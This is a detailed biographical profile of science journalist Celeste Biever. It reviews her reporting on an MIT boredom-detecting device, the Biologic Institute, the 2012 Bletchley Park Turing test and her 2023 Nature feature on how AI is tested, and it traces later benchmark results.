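# Celeste Biever: science journalist and news editor at Nature

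## Education, posts and early reporting

Celeste Biever is a science journalist based in Britain and the chief news and features editor of the journal *Nature*. She trained as a chemist, reported for the magazine *New Scientist*, and joined *Nature* in 2014. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several subjects she covers. She wrote about it at length in two articles, a 2012 report on a chatbot contest that she helped to judge and a 2023 *Nature* feature on how to test AI.

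Biever took undergraduate and master's degrees in chemistry at the University of Oxford, then a postgraduate diploma in journalism at City University London. She went into science journalism at *New Scientist*, a weekly that covers science and technology for general readers. She was writing for the magazine by the spring of 2006 and was its deputy news editor by 2012, but it is unclear when she started or when she held any posts in between. Two of her stories from 2006 concern laboratories, one in Massachusetts and one in Washington State, but they don't show which of the magazine's offices she worked from.

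Her first title at *Nature* and the date she took her current one are uncertain, but the year she moved there is better established.

### News and features at Nature

*Nature* is both a research journal and a news magazine. Scientists submit papers to the journal, and editors with scientific training decide which to send to outside experts and which to publish. The magazine has its own journalists, who report on science much as a newspaper's staff would, and it also runs opinion articles. The two staffs share only an editor in chief. Magdalena Skipper leads both, according to Metascience's short profile of her, *Magdalena Skipper*.

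Helen Pearson, who ran the magazine team for five years as chief magazine editor, wrote in *Editor of the Year award* (2022) that it had more than 65 people and published over 2,600 pieces in 2021, or about 50 a week, including opinion. Biever's title names news and features, which make up the reported part of this output. News stories are short and follow an event or a new finding, while features are long reported articles that may take months. The person in charge of both decides what the staff will cover, is responsible for the result, and writes few of the articles personally.

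*Nature* has at some point had a separate chief editor for features. Rainforest Journalism Fund's undated profile *Richard Monastersky* lists him as chief features editor in Washington, D.C., commissioning and editing features mainly on the Earth and planets, physical science, evolution and ecology. Biever's title covers both news and features, but the profile doesn't show when the two roles were combined. An editor's title also doesn't show who did what on a given article. The stories that *Nature*'s reporters produce under Biever are their own work, and her journalism is easier to judge from the pieces that carry her name.

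### A device that detects boredom

One of these, published in *New Scientist* on 1 April 2006, described a device that the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was developing for autistic people who find it hard to tell whether a listener has lost interest. Boing Boing's *Device tells you if you're boring* (2006), a blog post that relayed the story three days before the issue's cover date, describes a camera clipped to a pair of glasses that films the listener's face and sends the pictures to a small computer. Software then estimates the listener's emotional state, and the device vibrates if the listener does not seem engaged.

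Rana el Kaliouby, a researcher at the lab, developed the software using machine learning. The program learned from more than 100 eight-second video clips of actors expressing particular emotions, linking movements of the face and head with the state each actor was portraying. It could then sort new footage into six states: agreeing, disagreeing, concentrating, thinking, unsure and interested. Boredom is not one of the six, so a warning of boredom has to be inferred from the others, for example from a lack of interest.

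Biever reported that the program was right 90 per cent of the time on new clips of actors and 64 per cent of the time on footage of ordinary people. The lower figure is far better than guessing among six options, but the program was still wrong more than a third of the time. The gap matters more than either figure because the wearer would meet ordinary people. Someone in a real conversation may barely show the uncertainty that an actor makes plain when asked.

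El Kaliouby's group was still changing the design months later. In November, MIT Technology Review's *Help for Autism* (2006) described a prototype with the camera hung from the neck and the computer worn on a belt, and called it a teaching tool. El Kaliouby was building it with Alea Teeters, a graduate student, and Rosalind Picard, a professor at the lab.

### "The God Lab"

In December of the same year, *New Scientist* published "The God Lab", Biever's four-page investigation of the Biologic Institute, a research centre in the Seattle area. Much of the institute's money came from the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design. Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Most biologists regard it as a form of creationism.

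A year earlier, in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania had ruled that a school district could not present intelligent design in biology classes because it was religion and not science. The judge reasoned in part that intelligent design had produced no research of its own, an objection that a working laboratory with results would answer.

Biever had trouble finding out what the laboratory did. NCSE's *New Scientist visits God Lab* quotes her as writing that a visitor was "liable to get a chilly reception". NCSE, the National Center for Science Education, is an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, and its summary is not neutral. Longer extracts survive in *New Scientist Investigates the Biologic Institute*, a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that opposes creationism. Of the institute's four directors, only George Weber would speak to her openly. Weber was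 a retired professor of business at Whitworth College, a Presbyterian college in Spokane, and had no scientific background. Biever also described him as head of the Spokane chapter of Reasons to Believe, a Christian organisation that disputes Darwinism, but the chapter said he was only a member.

Weber told Biever that the institute was doing "what we might call lab science in intelligent design" and that "the objective is to challenge the scientific community on naturalism". Naturalism here means the working rule that science explains nature by natural causes alone. Weber was no longer on the board by the time the article went to press. Douglas Axe, the institute's senior researcher and spokesman, told Biever by email that Weber had "seriously misunderstood the purpose of Biologic" and had misrepresented it.

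Axe did not mention religion in his own account. He wrote that the main aim was "to show that the design perspective can lead to better science". The projects under way covered the origin of metabolic pathways in bacteria (the chains of chemical reactions by which a cell processes its food), the evolution of gene order in bacteria, the evolution of protein folds (the shapes into which proteins settle), and a computational system for studying the evolution of artificial genes. These are all ordinary topics in biology. But Axe also expected the institute to "contribute substantially to the scientific case for intelligent design", which NCSE found hard to reconcile with his stated aim. The two are not strictly incompatible, since a laboratory could hope to do good biology and find evidence of design along the way. Still, the hope of finding such evidence puts Axe much closer to Weber than his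 email suggests.

The outside experts in the article disagreed about what the laboratory was for. Ronald Numbers, a historian of creationism, thought it was valuable for morale because leaders of the movement could tell their supporters that they had real scientists at work. Barbara Forrest, a philosopher who had testified against intelligent design in the Dover case, expected the movement to use the laboratory's findings for publicity. According to a sidebar, supporters had already overstated what Axe's earlier research showed. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick who had testified for the other side, was more welcoming. He said the work might offer a model of how religiously motivated people could go into the laboratory, whether or not it did any damage to evolution.

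*New Scientist* gave its own opinion, separate from Biever's reporting, in an editorial in the same issue, "It's still about religion". The editorial said that the institute's studies should be welcomed because their topics were of current interest, but it objected to how campaigners would use them. It said that campaigners could cite any study that pointed to a feature of unknown evolutionary origin as support for a designer, and compared this with how the tobacco and oil industries had used research.

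Three of the institute's researchers, Axe, Brendan Dixon and Ann Gauger, replied in a letter that the magazine printed on 13 January 2007. Ian Musgrave, a critic who contributed to a book against intelligent design, describes their argument in *My letter to New Scientist*. The three said they were convinced that intelligent design would lead to good science, and they insisted on finishing their projects before discussing them. If nature cannot produce complex systems without intelligent input, they wrote, "whole new fields open up", and biologists might learn from engineers. Musgrave replied that biologists and engineers had worked together for as long as both fields had existed. In response to the researchers' refusal to discuss unfinished projects, he pointed out that the Discovery Institute had not waited for results before sending DVDs to schools and paying for court cases.

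Many scientists keep quiet about unfinished work, so the institute's reticence alone was poor evidence of a hidden agenda. Biever's case was stronger because Weber had stated the objective on the record while serving as a director, and he left immediately afterwards. She could not show why he left. She wrote that he had gone "following his communication with New Scientist", which gives the order of events without calling it a dismissal. Occam's Typewriter's *The Biologic Institute has evolved!* (2008), a blog post written when the institute put up a new website, was less careful and took the episode to mean that a director could lose a seat on the board for talking to the press.

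Despite the scepticism in "The God Lab", the Discovery Institute cited the article within days of publication as proof that research on intelligent design was under way.

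## The 2012 Turing test that Biever judged

On 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth, Biever was one of 30 judges in a Turing test at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Turing worked as a codebreaker in the Second World War. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and must tell a hidden machine from a hidden person. Biever, then deputy news editor of *New Scientist*, also reported on the event.

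### Turing's imitation game

Turing described the test in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, a judge sends written questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a computer took the man's place.

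In the best-known form of the test, a judge questions a computer and a person side by side and has to say which is which. The judge may ask about anything, and everyone types, so the judge can't rely on voices or faces. Turing also mentioned a version with only one hidden party, which he compared to a viva voce, or oral examination. HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* quotes him as accepting that whether machines can pass is "not the same as" whether they think, though he found the first question "near enough" to the second.

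In the paper, Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A judge guessing between two candidates would be right half the time, so the forecast describes a machine that does well but that judges still identify more often than not.

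### The contest at Bletchley Park

Biever's *Bot with boyish personality wins biggest Turing test* (2012) reports that the contest had more than 150 conversations, with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five chatbots. Huma Shah, the University of Reading researcher who organised it, told Biever that it was the biggest Turing test ever. Biever compared it with the Loebner Prize, the best-known contest of its kind, which began in 1991, was held annually and typically had four judges and four chatbots.

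*Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, a later and fuller account by Shah, Warwick and colleagues, reports 180 tests, equal to six rounds for each of 30 judges. In 60 of them the judge questioned a program and a human side by side, and in 30 a program alone. The other 90 were controls, in which the judge faced two humans, two programs or a single human. Every round lasted five minutes, so a judge with two conversations had to divide the time between them. Afterwards the judge marked each hidden party as human, machine or unsure.

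Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist for a father, won the contest. It fooled its judges 29 per cent of the time. JFred came a close second and Cleverbot third, ahead of Ultra Hal and Elbot. Goostman did much better than the field as a whole, which passed for human in 13 (14 per cent) of the 90 tests where a judge faced a single program.

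Some of Goostman's rivals built their replies by imitating people they had already chatted with or by searching Twitter for ideas. Vladimir Veselov, Goostman's creator, instead gave it one fixed character. Rollo Carpenter, who created Cleverbot, told Biever that Veselov "has created very much a person where Cleverbot is everybody". Veselov made the character a 13-year-old boy because, he said, a boy that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing".

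Biever asked John Barnden, an AI researcher at the University of Birmingham and a fellow judge, whether Goostman's character had won it the contest. Barnden thought that any appearance of personality would probably sway judges. But he warned against treating it as the reason for the win, because knowing that would require comparing the program with a version whose personality was suppressed. Nobody had made that comparison. Other explanations of Goostman's success were also guesses, though sensible ones. Owano (2012), in *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize*, tried the program, found it hard to see why anyone had believed it, and suggested that the judges had made allowances for a Ukrainian boy's English.

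### Biever's verdicts

Barnden told Biever that he cared more about whether a reply was relevant and had some content. Biever agreed, writing that in some of her conversations she knew she was talking to a machine because "the entity didn't seem to follow the sense of the conversation". Dan Falk, another science journalist on the panel, noticed much the same thing. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Turing Test Measures Something, But It’s Not “Intelligence”* (2014), he recalled typing a simple joke and getting a reply about hamburgers. He also found that five minutes passed quickly, which helps the programs because greetings don't reveal that they are machines, and their difficulties start later.

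Not every judge caught these lapses. Shah and colleagues print several conversations in which a judge took a program for a human. One judge asked whether the hidden party was from England and was told that there was Wi-Fi in the pub. A couple of minutes later the judge wrote, "You sound suspiciously human." Another judge asked about the last film the other party had seen. The program, which gave its age as 13, answered by asking what the judge did for a living, and that judge also marked it as human. A third judge accepted a program that had said it could not really perceive colour and saw only "the RGB values", the numbers a computer uses to store a colour.

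Biever was "delighted by how funny, and zany" some of her conversations were with what she took to be machines, and she wrote that they made her think again about what makes humans human. The printed transcripts show what she may have had in mind. In one, a program says that its guinea pig squeals Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" every morning and that the neighbours probably want to cut the animal's throat. The judge in that conversation mistook the program for the human, and the human, who had been chatting about films and trains, for the machine.

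Judges made that kind of double mistake in four of the eight cases where a program fooled a judge who was also talking to a human. Biever could have made it too. She pointed out that the organisers had yet to give their award for best judge, "so I don't actually know how often I was right". Her account is good evidence of how the conversations felt but not of how easy the programs were to spot, and she did not claim it was.

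Other judges have been less careful. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015) describe an Oxford philosophy professor who took part in nine tests with some students in 2008. The group later wrote in a journal that telling machines from humans had been easy every time, but according to the organisers' records they were right in five of the nine tests.

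### Thirty per cent as a pass mark

Biever also wrote that, according to Turing, a machine that fooled people 30 per cent of the time "would have beaten the test", and that Goostman had fallen just short. The figure comes from Turing's 1950 forecast of how well computers would be doing by about 2000, and he did not say in that passage that a computer that did this well would have passed a test.

The organisers had made this mistake before Biever did. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) had reported that no program in a 2008 contest achieved "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". The figure spread after Biever's article. Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012), which credits *New Scientist*, went further than Biever and said that Turing would have considered a machine that reached it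 intelligent.

The pass mark made headlines two years later, when the same organisers ran another contest with the same five programs at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Each of 30 judges questioned Goostman once, alongside a human. Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that ten judges (33 per cent) failed to identify it as a machine. Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at Reading, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

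Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had written a book on the test, rejected the claim within days. In his view, a machine passes when judges do no better than chance at identifying it in an open-ended conversation. The judges in London had identified Goostman correctly about two times in three. Shieber said that Turing's 1950 forecast concerned a much easier test, and that Eliza might have met it decades early. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back on them, and Shieber thought Goostman relied on the same tricks. He also objected to the five-minute limit. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist and one of the London judges, estimated that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each party in that time.

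Warwick and Shah concede that Turing's sentence looks more like a prediction. They defend using it by arguing that Turing gave figures for the test nowhere else, and they add that he said in 1952 that a machine must fool "a considerable portion of a jury". They also hold that passing has no bearing on human-like intelligence and shows only that a program can keep up a convincing conversation for a few minutes. The two sides therefore largely agree on what Goostman could do but disagree about whether to call it passing.

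Shieber's argument is stronger. In 1950 Turing asked whether a judge would go wrong as often with a computer as with a man, and that question includes no 30 per cent threshold. In 1952 he told the BBC that it would be a hundred years before a machine passed. If 30 per cent after five minutes were the pass mark, he would have pushed his predicted date back by half a century in two years. He may have done so, but the two estimates are easier to reconcile if the earlier one was for a stage on the way to passing.

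Even by the organisers' standard, it is doubtful that Goostman was the first program to pass. In September 2011, Cleverbot was tested at a festival in Guwahati, India, where 30 volunteers each chatted for four minutes with a hidden party. Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), relaying a report in *New Scientist*, said that voters judged Cleverbot human 59.3 per cent of the time and called this a pass. Biever's article, published nine months later, does not mention it. Cleverbot came third at Bletchley Park with a score below 29 per cent, which suggests that these percentages depend heavily on the judges and the rules.

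### The margin of error on 29 per cent

The other doubtful claim in the article came from Veselov, who told Biever that the number of conversations made the result more statistically significant than that of any earlier Turing test. Biever attributed the claim to him and did not examine it. Checking it requires knowing how many conversations Goostman had, because the 150 in the article were spread over five programs.

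Goostman very probably fooled seven judges in 24 conversations. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) gives the 29 per cent score more exactly as 29.17 per cent, which is seven out of 24. For any total up to 150, only multiples of 24 produce this figure, and the next one, 48, is far more than one program's share. If the programs appeared equally often, the design that Shah and colleagues describe gives each of them 30 conversations: six alone with a judge, 12 beside a human and 12 beside another program. Leaving out the six alone with a judge would give 24, though it is not certain that the organisers counted this way.

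The usual 95 per cent margin of error on a proportion p from n conversations is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For seven out of 24, the margin is 18 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 47 per cent. With an assumed 30 conversations, the margin is 16 points. It would be seven points if all 150 conversations had been with Goostman.

The test was too small for the one-point gap between 29 and 30 per cent to be meaningful, since telling the two scores apart would take about 7,900 conversations. If one more judge had been fooled in 2012, the score would have been eight out of 24, or 33 per cent, the same score that Warwick announced as a pass two years later. The small sample also makes the order of the programs uncertain, particularly as JFred was close behind.

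Veselov was right if he was thinking of the Loebner Prize, where there are four judges and a program's score can move only in steps of 25 points. The test in Guwahati is harder to compare. Only half of the 30 volunteers talked to Cleverbot, so there were fewer separate conversations than Goostman had, but an audience also voted, and the organisers collected 1,334 votes. Many votes on the same few conversations provide much less evidence than the same number of votes on different ones. The 2012 contest had more conversations than earlier ones, which made it more informative, but it was still too small to support a claim about 30 per cent.

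The 2012 Turing test was also too small to answer the organisers' main question, which was whether it is harder for a program to fool a judge beside a human than alone with the judge. Shah and colleagues concluded that it is, by a factor of almost two. They reported success rates of 13 per cent beside a human and 23 per cent alone, but the second figure includes two verdicts of "unsure". Without those, programs fooled the judge in eight of 60 tests beside a human and five of 30 alone, and one fewer success alone would have made the two rates identical.

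## The 2023 Nature feature on testing AI

Biever returned to the Turing test on 27 July 2023, in a four-page feature for *Nature*. By then the chatbots under debate ran on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next words. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, was eight months old. Biever's article was about how these systems did well in hard exams and wrote fluent essays, yet failed visual puzzles that most people find easy.

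Nature published the article online as *ChatGPT broke the Turing test* (2023) and in print under a nearly opposite headline, "The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail". The text supports the print headline better, with published scores. Nobody in the article gives ChatGPT a Turing test, and the researchers Biever interviewed said only that LLMs would probably fool many people in short conversations. "Broke" could also mean that ChatGPT had made the test useless, but the article's criticisms of the test apply equally to the chatbots of 2012.

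### The Turing test after ChatGPT

Rob Wortham, a computer scientist, helps run the society that hosted the Loebner Prize from 2014 until the contest ended in 2019. He told Biever that LLMs would now have a good chance of fooling the contest's judges. Her main evidence was an online game from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game, which more than 1.5 million people played in a month. Players chatted for two minutes, usually long enough for four or five messages each, and then guessed whether the other side was a person or a bot.

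The bots ran on several LLMs, including GPT-4, and the company wrote a character for each. One was a production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes, was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions. Eugene Goostman's creator had used much the same method in 2012.

Biever reported that players correctly identified the bots 60 per cent of the time, which the company said was not much better than chance. That figure makes the bots look more convincing than they were. Players judged the other party to be human in 73 per cent of games with people but only 40 per cent of games with bots, and the two rates would be equal if players could not tell them apart. Some people also pretended to be bots, which probably narrowed the gap.

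François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, told Biever that he could still catch an LLM easily. He would take a scenario that would have appeared many times in its training data and change it, and the model would often give the answer to the familiar version. He also thought the Turing test was a bad goal for computer science because it rewards programmers for tricks: "It's all about trying to deceive the jury." Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, pointed out that Turing had left too many details open for the test to have exact rules. Biever's 2012 report treated 30 per cent as a pass mark, but the feature is more careful and gives none. It doesn't mention that Biever had once been a judge.

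GPT-4 did not match people in a fuller test later that year. According to *Who are you?* (2026), GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7 per cent of conversations when given the best instructions the researchers found, compared with 66 per cent for real people. In 2024 Mitchell told Communications of the ACM that LLMs had not passed the Turing test.

That changed with a three-party test the same researchers first reported in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge chat with a person and a program at the same time and pick the human. After five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56 per cent and Eliza, the 1960s program, 23 per cent. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, and the researchers also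 ran a version with 15-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 meets the standard that Stuart Shieber applied to Goostman, at least for five-minute conversations.

The result depended heavily on the researchers' instruction that GPT-4.5 play a particular kind of person. Without it, the model's score fell to 36 per cent. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers who showed that a machine could pass, said that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". His co-author Cameron Jones called it "a game about lying for the models". Both remarks support Chollet's complaint about deception.

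Chollet's other claim, that an expert could still catch an LLM, is harder to settle. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 37 games with no time limit, in which all but one judge correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. But that model is older than GPT-4.5, and its instructions to use formal language may have made it easier to spot. The researchers had also excluded people from computer science, so the judges weren't experts. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that only 47 per cent of final judgements were correct in a Finnish test of 36 games, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make the model easier to identify. Ordinary judges can no longer reliably identify an LLM in short conversations, but these tests don't show how well someone with Chollet's knowledge would do.

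### What an exam score means

Most researchers assess AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Some have also used exams written for people. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on about 30 exams when it released the model in March 2023. GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, would have placed it in the top 10 per cent of test-takers.

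One reason to doubt such scores is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then answer correctly from memory. OpenAI looked for strings of words that appeared in both the questions and the training data, and found that removing the matches made little difference to the scores. Some researchers doubted that this check was strict enough. A search for matching words can easily miss a reworded question. Sam Bowman, a language-technology scientist at New York University who also worked for the AI company Anthropic, agreed that contamination "complicates the claims a little bit" but didn't think it changed the overall picture.

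As her own check, Mitchell slightly reworded a question from a business exam that ChatGPT had passed. ChatGPT got it wrong, although anyone who could answer the original should have been able to answer the new version. A single question is weak evidence about a whole exam, but it shows why contamination matters, since a memorised answer is of little help once the question changes.

Even without contamination, a test score may not indicate the same abilities in a model as in a person. Someone who passes a bar exam can probably read an unfamiliar contract, follow an argument and adapt to a new kind of case, because these abilities tend to go together in people. Mitchell argued that they need not go together in an LLM. An LLM has learned connections between words on a scale that no person could, and it may reach an answer through some quirk of the wording. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist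 at New York University, went further and said LLMs showed that fluent language was possible "without genuine understanding".

Nick Ryder, a researcher at OpenAI, told Biever that nobody should derive "any amount of equivalence" from comparing a person's result with a model's, and that the scores described only how the model did on each task. Biever also reports that OpenAI had presented the model's bar exam result as a rank among human candidates, but does not point out that this invites the comparison Ryder ruled out.

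### ConceptARC

New puzzles are one way to avoid contamination, at least until they are published. In 2019 Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The program that won a 2020 contest solved 21 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Biever gave a figure of 80 per cent for people, citing a study that used 40 of the 1,000 puzzles.

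Mitchell's team made an easier set of puzzles, ConceptARC, so that even small progress by machines would be visible. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

In one puzzle on the concept of sameness, the example grids contain several shapes, some of which disappear. The rule is to keep the shapes that match each other, so a test grid with two crosses and a square would lose the square. A solver might instead guess that the rule is to keep the largest shapes, or those of a certain colour, and has to check each guess against every example. Another sameness puzzle keeps lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid into halves, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only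 the left one if they differ. A shortcut that works on one of these puzzles is unlikely to work on all ten.

The researchers gave the puzzles to 415 people online and to GPT-4, allowing three guesses at each test grid. People averaged 91 per cent across the concepts and scored no lower than 83 per cent on any of them. GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on "center" and less than 30 per cent on every other concept, with a low of 3 per cent on "extract objects". Its average works out at 19 per cent. The winner of the 2020 contest, a program built only for ARC puzzles, averaged 51 per cent.

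The human score covers only people who were making an effort. The researchers excluded 67 others who failed very simple puzzles or gave empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers. Excluding them was sensible in a study of paid volunteers, and it can't account for a gap of more than 70 points.

Bowman's better objection was that ConceptARC is a visual test, while the public version of GPT-4 accepted only text. The researchers had to turn each grid into numbers, so that a row of red, blue, black and blue squares became 2 1 0 1. A vertical line that is obvious in a picture became a digit repeated at the same position in successive rows. Mitchell accepted that the comparison with people might not be "totally fair".

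Another team had used 1D-ARC, in which every pattern fits in a single row, to try to reduce the problem. GPT-4 did better on it, but Sam Acquaviva, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Biever that the improvement was too small to suggest that GPT-4 was reliably finding the rules. He and Mitchell doubted that a version of GPT-4 that could see images would do much better on ConceptARC.

### Evidence for reasoning

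Bowman also pointed to experiments that he thought showed a basic ability to reason. In one, Kenneth Li of Harvard University and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid. The model became very good at suggesting legal moves. Li's group argued that it chose moves by keeping track of the board.

If the researchers were right, training a system to predict what comes next can give it some internal picture of what it is predicting. That would counter the claim that such training can produce only surface statistics. The result is weaker evidence about GPT-4, because the Othello model learned from the moves of one game with fixed rules. Biever doesn't explain how the researchers detected the picture of the board, so readers can't judge from the feature how strong the evidence was.

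Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft found that an early version of GPT-4 passed psychologists' tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. They concluded that GPT-4 could be seen as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Mitchell called the study "more like anthropology" because it wasn't systematic. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, said he would want evidence of the process behind the answers, since a machine could give the same answers as a person without having theory of mind.

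### How later models did

GPT-4's score on ConceptARC is now out of date. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested newer models that work through a problem step by step before answering. Given the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 scored 77 per cent on its first try, compared with 73 per cent for people on theirs.

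With the grids as images, o3 scored only 6 per cent, or 29 per cent when it could also write and run code. Mitchell and Acquaviva had been right to doubt that sight would help much. The result also complicates Bowman's objection that the rows of numbers were unfair to GPT-4, because these models did much better with numbers than with pictures.

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had used. About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers on text grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended. For people the figure was about 7 per cent, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules people gave. In one puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by finding the least common colours and sorting them by their code numbers, which have nothing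 to do with the puzzle. Mitchell had warned about this kind of shortcut in 2023.

The result was the opposite for images, where o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but drew the correct grid for only 29 per cent, even with code. Bowman had said that a poor score on ConceptARC didn't prove that a model lacked the underlying ability, and he was right at least for images.

Since then the best models have nearly completed the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent in its *Results* table in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. Models have also improved quickly on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24 per cent, and GPT-6.2 scores 95.8 per cent.

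ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when it launched, R&D World reported. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent using software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run with that software, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. Its best score was 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes.

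Chollet had told Biever that ARC was meant to test "your ability to adapt to things you have not seen before", which he considered the essence of intelligence. By that measure AI has made enormous progress since 2023, and the claim in the print headline no longer holds for the leading models. Bowman correctly expected future LLMs to reason better. ARC Prize still does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

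Contamination remains a problem, including for ConceptARC, whose puzzles have been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, which people then checked. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right, with 83 per cent on "center" puzzles and 33 per cent on "count" puzzles. Each new puzzle has ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model that has found a puzzle's rule should rarely miss a grid, so a model can have a high average and still be quite unreliable. But the researchers tested only models that anyone can download, and left out those at the top of ARC Prize's table.

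Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, told Biever that no single test would replace Turing's: "There's no Rubicon, no one line." The ARC series supports his view so far, because its designers have had to make a harder version each time models caught up.

### The two camps and Biever's own views

Early in the feature, Ullman describes how some researchers saw glimmers of reasoning or understanding in LLMs, while others, including himself and Mitchell, were much more cautious. He attributes the split to a lack of conclusive evidence, because "there's no Geiger counter" for intelligence.

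Biever includes both camps but gives the critics more space. Bowman replies to them on contamination and on ConceptARC, and then gets a section for his own case. Mitchell designed the central test and also comments on the Turing test, exams and Bubeck's study, and Ullman, Lake, Chollet and Acquaviva add further doubts. The page design also favors the critics. One of the two enlarged quotations is Bubeck's "GPT-4 certainly does not think like a person", without the rest of his sentence, in which he said that GPT-4 achieves its capabilities in its own way.

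Biever herself calls the breadth of LLMs' abilities "striking", given that they work like autocomplete. She also says flatly that they can't solve simple visual logic puzzles, which was too strong even in 2023, because GPT-4 had solved some. She does not say whether she thinks LLMs reason.

LLMs might soon be used in medicine and law, and Mitchell said that using them safely depends on knowing their abilities and weaknesses. This is the feature's only remark about safety, and it concerns reliability. Neither Mitchell nor Biever discusses larger dangers from AI in the article. There is no readily available record of another AI article, talk or interview by Biever since she joined *Nature*, or of any opinion of hers on AI risk.
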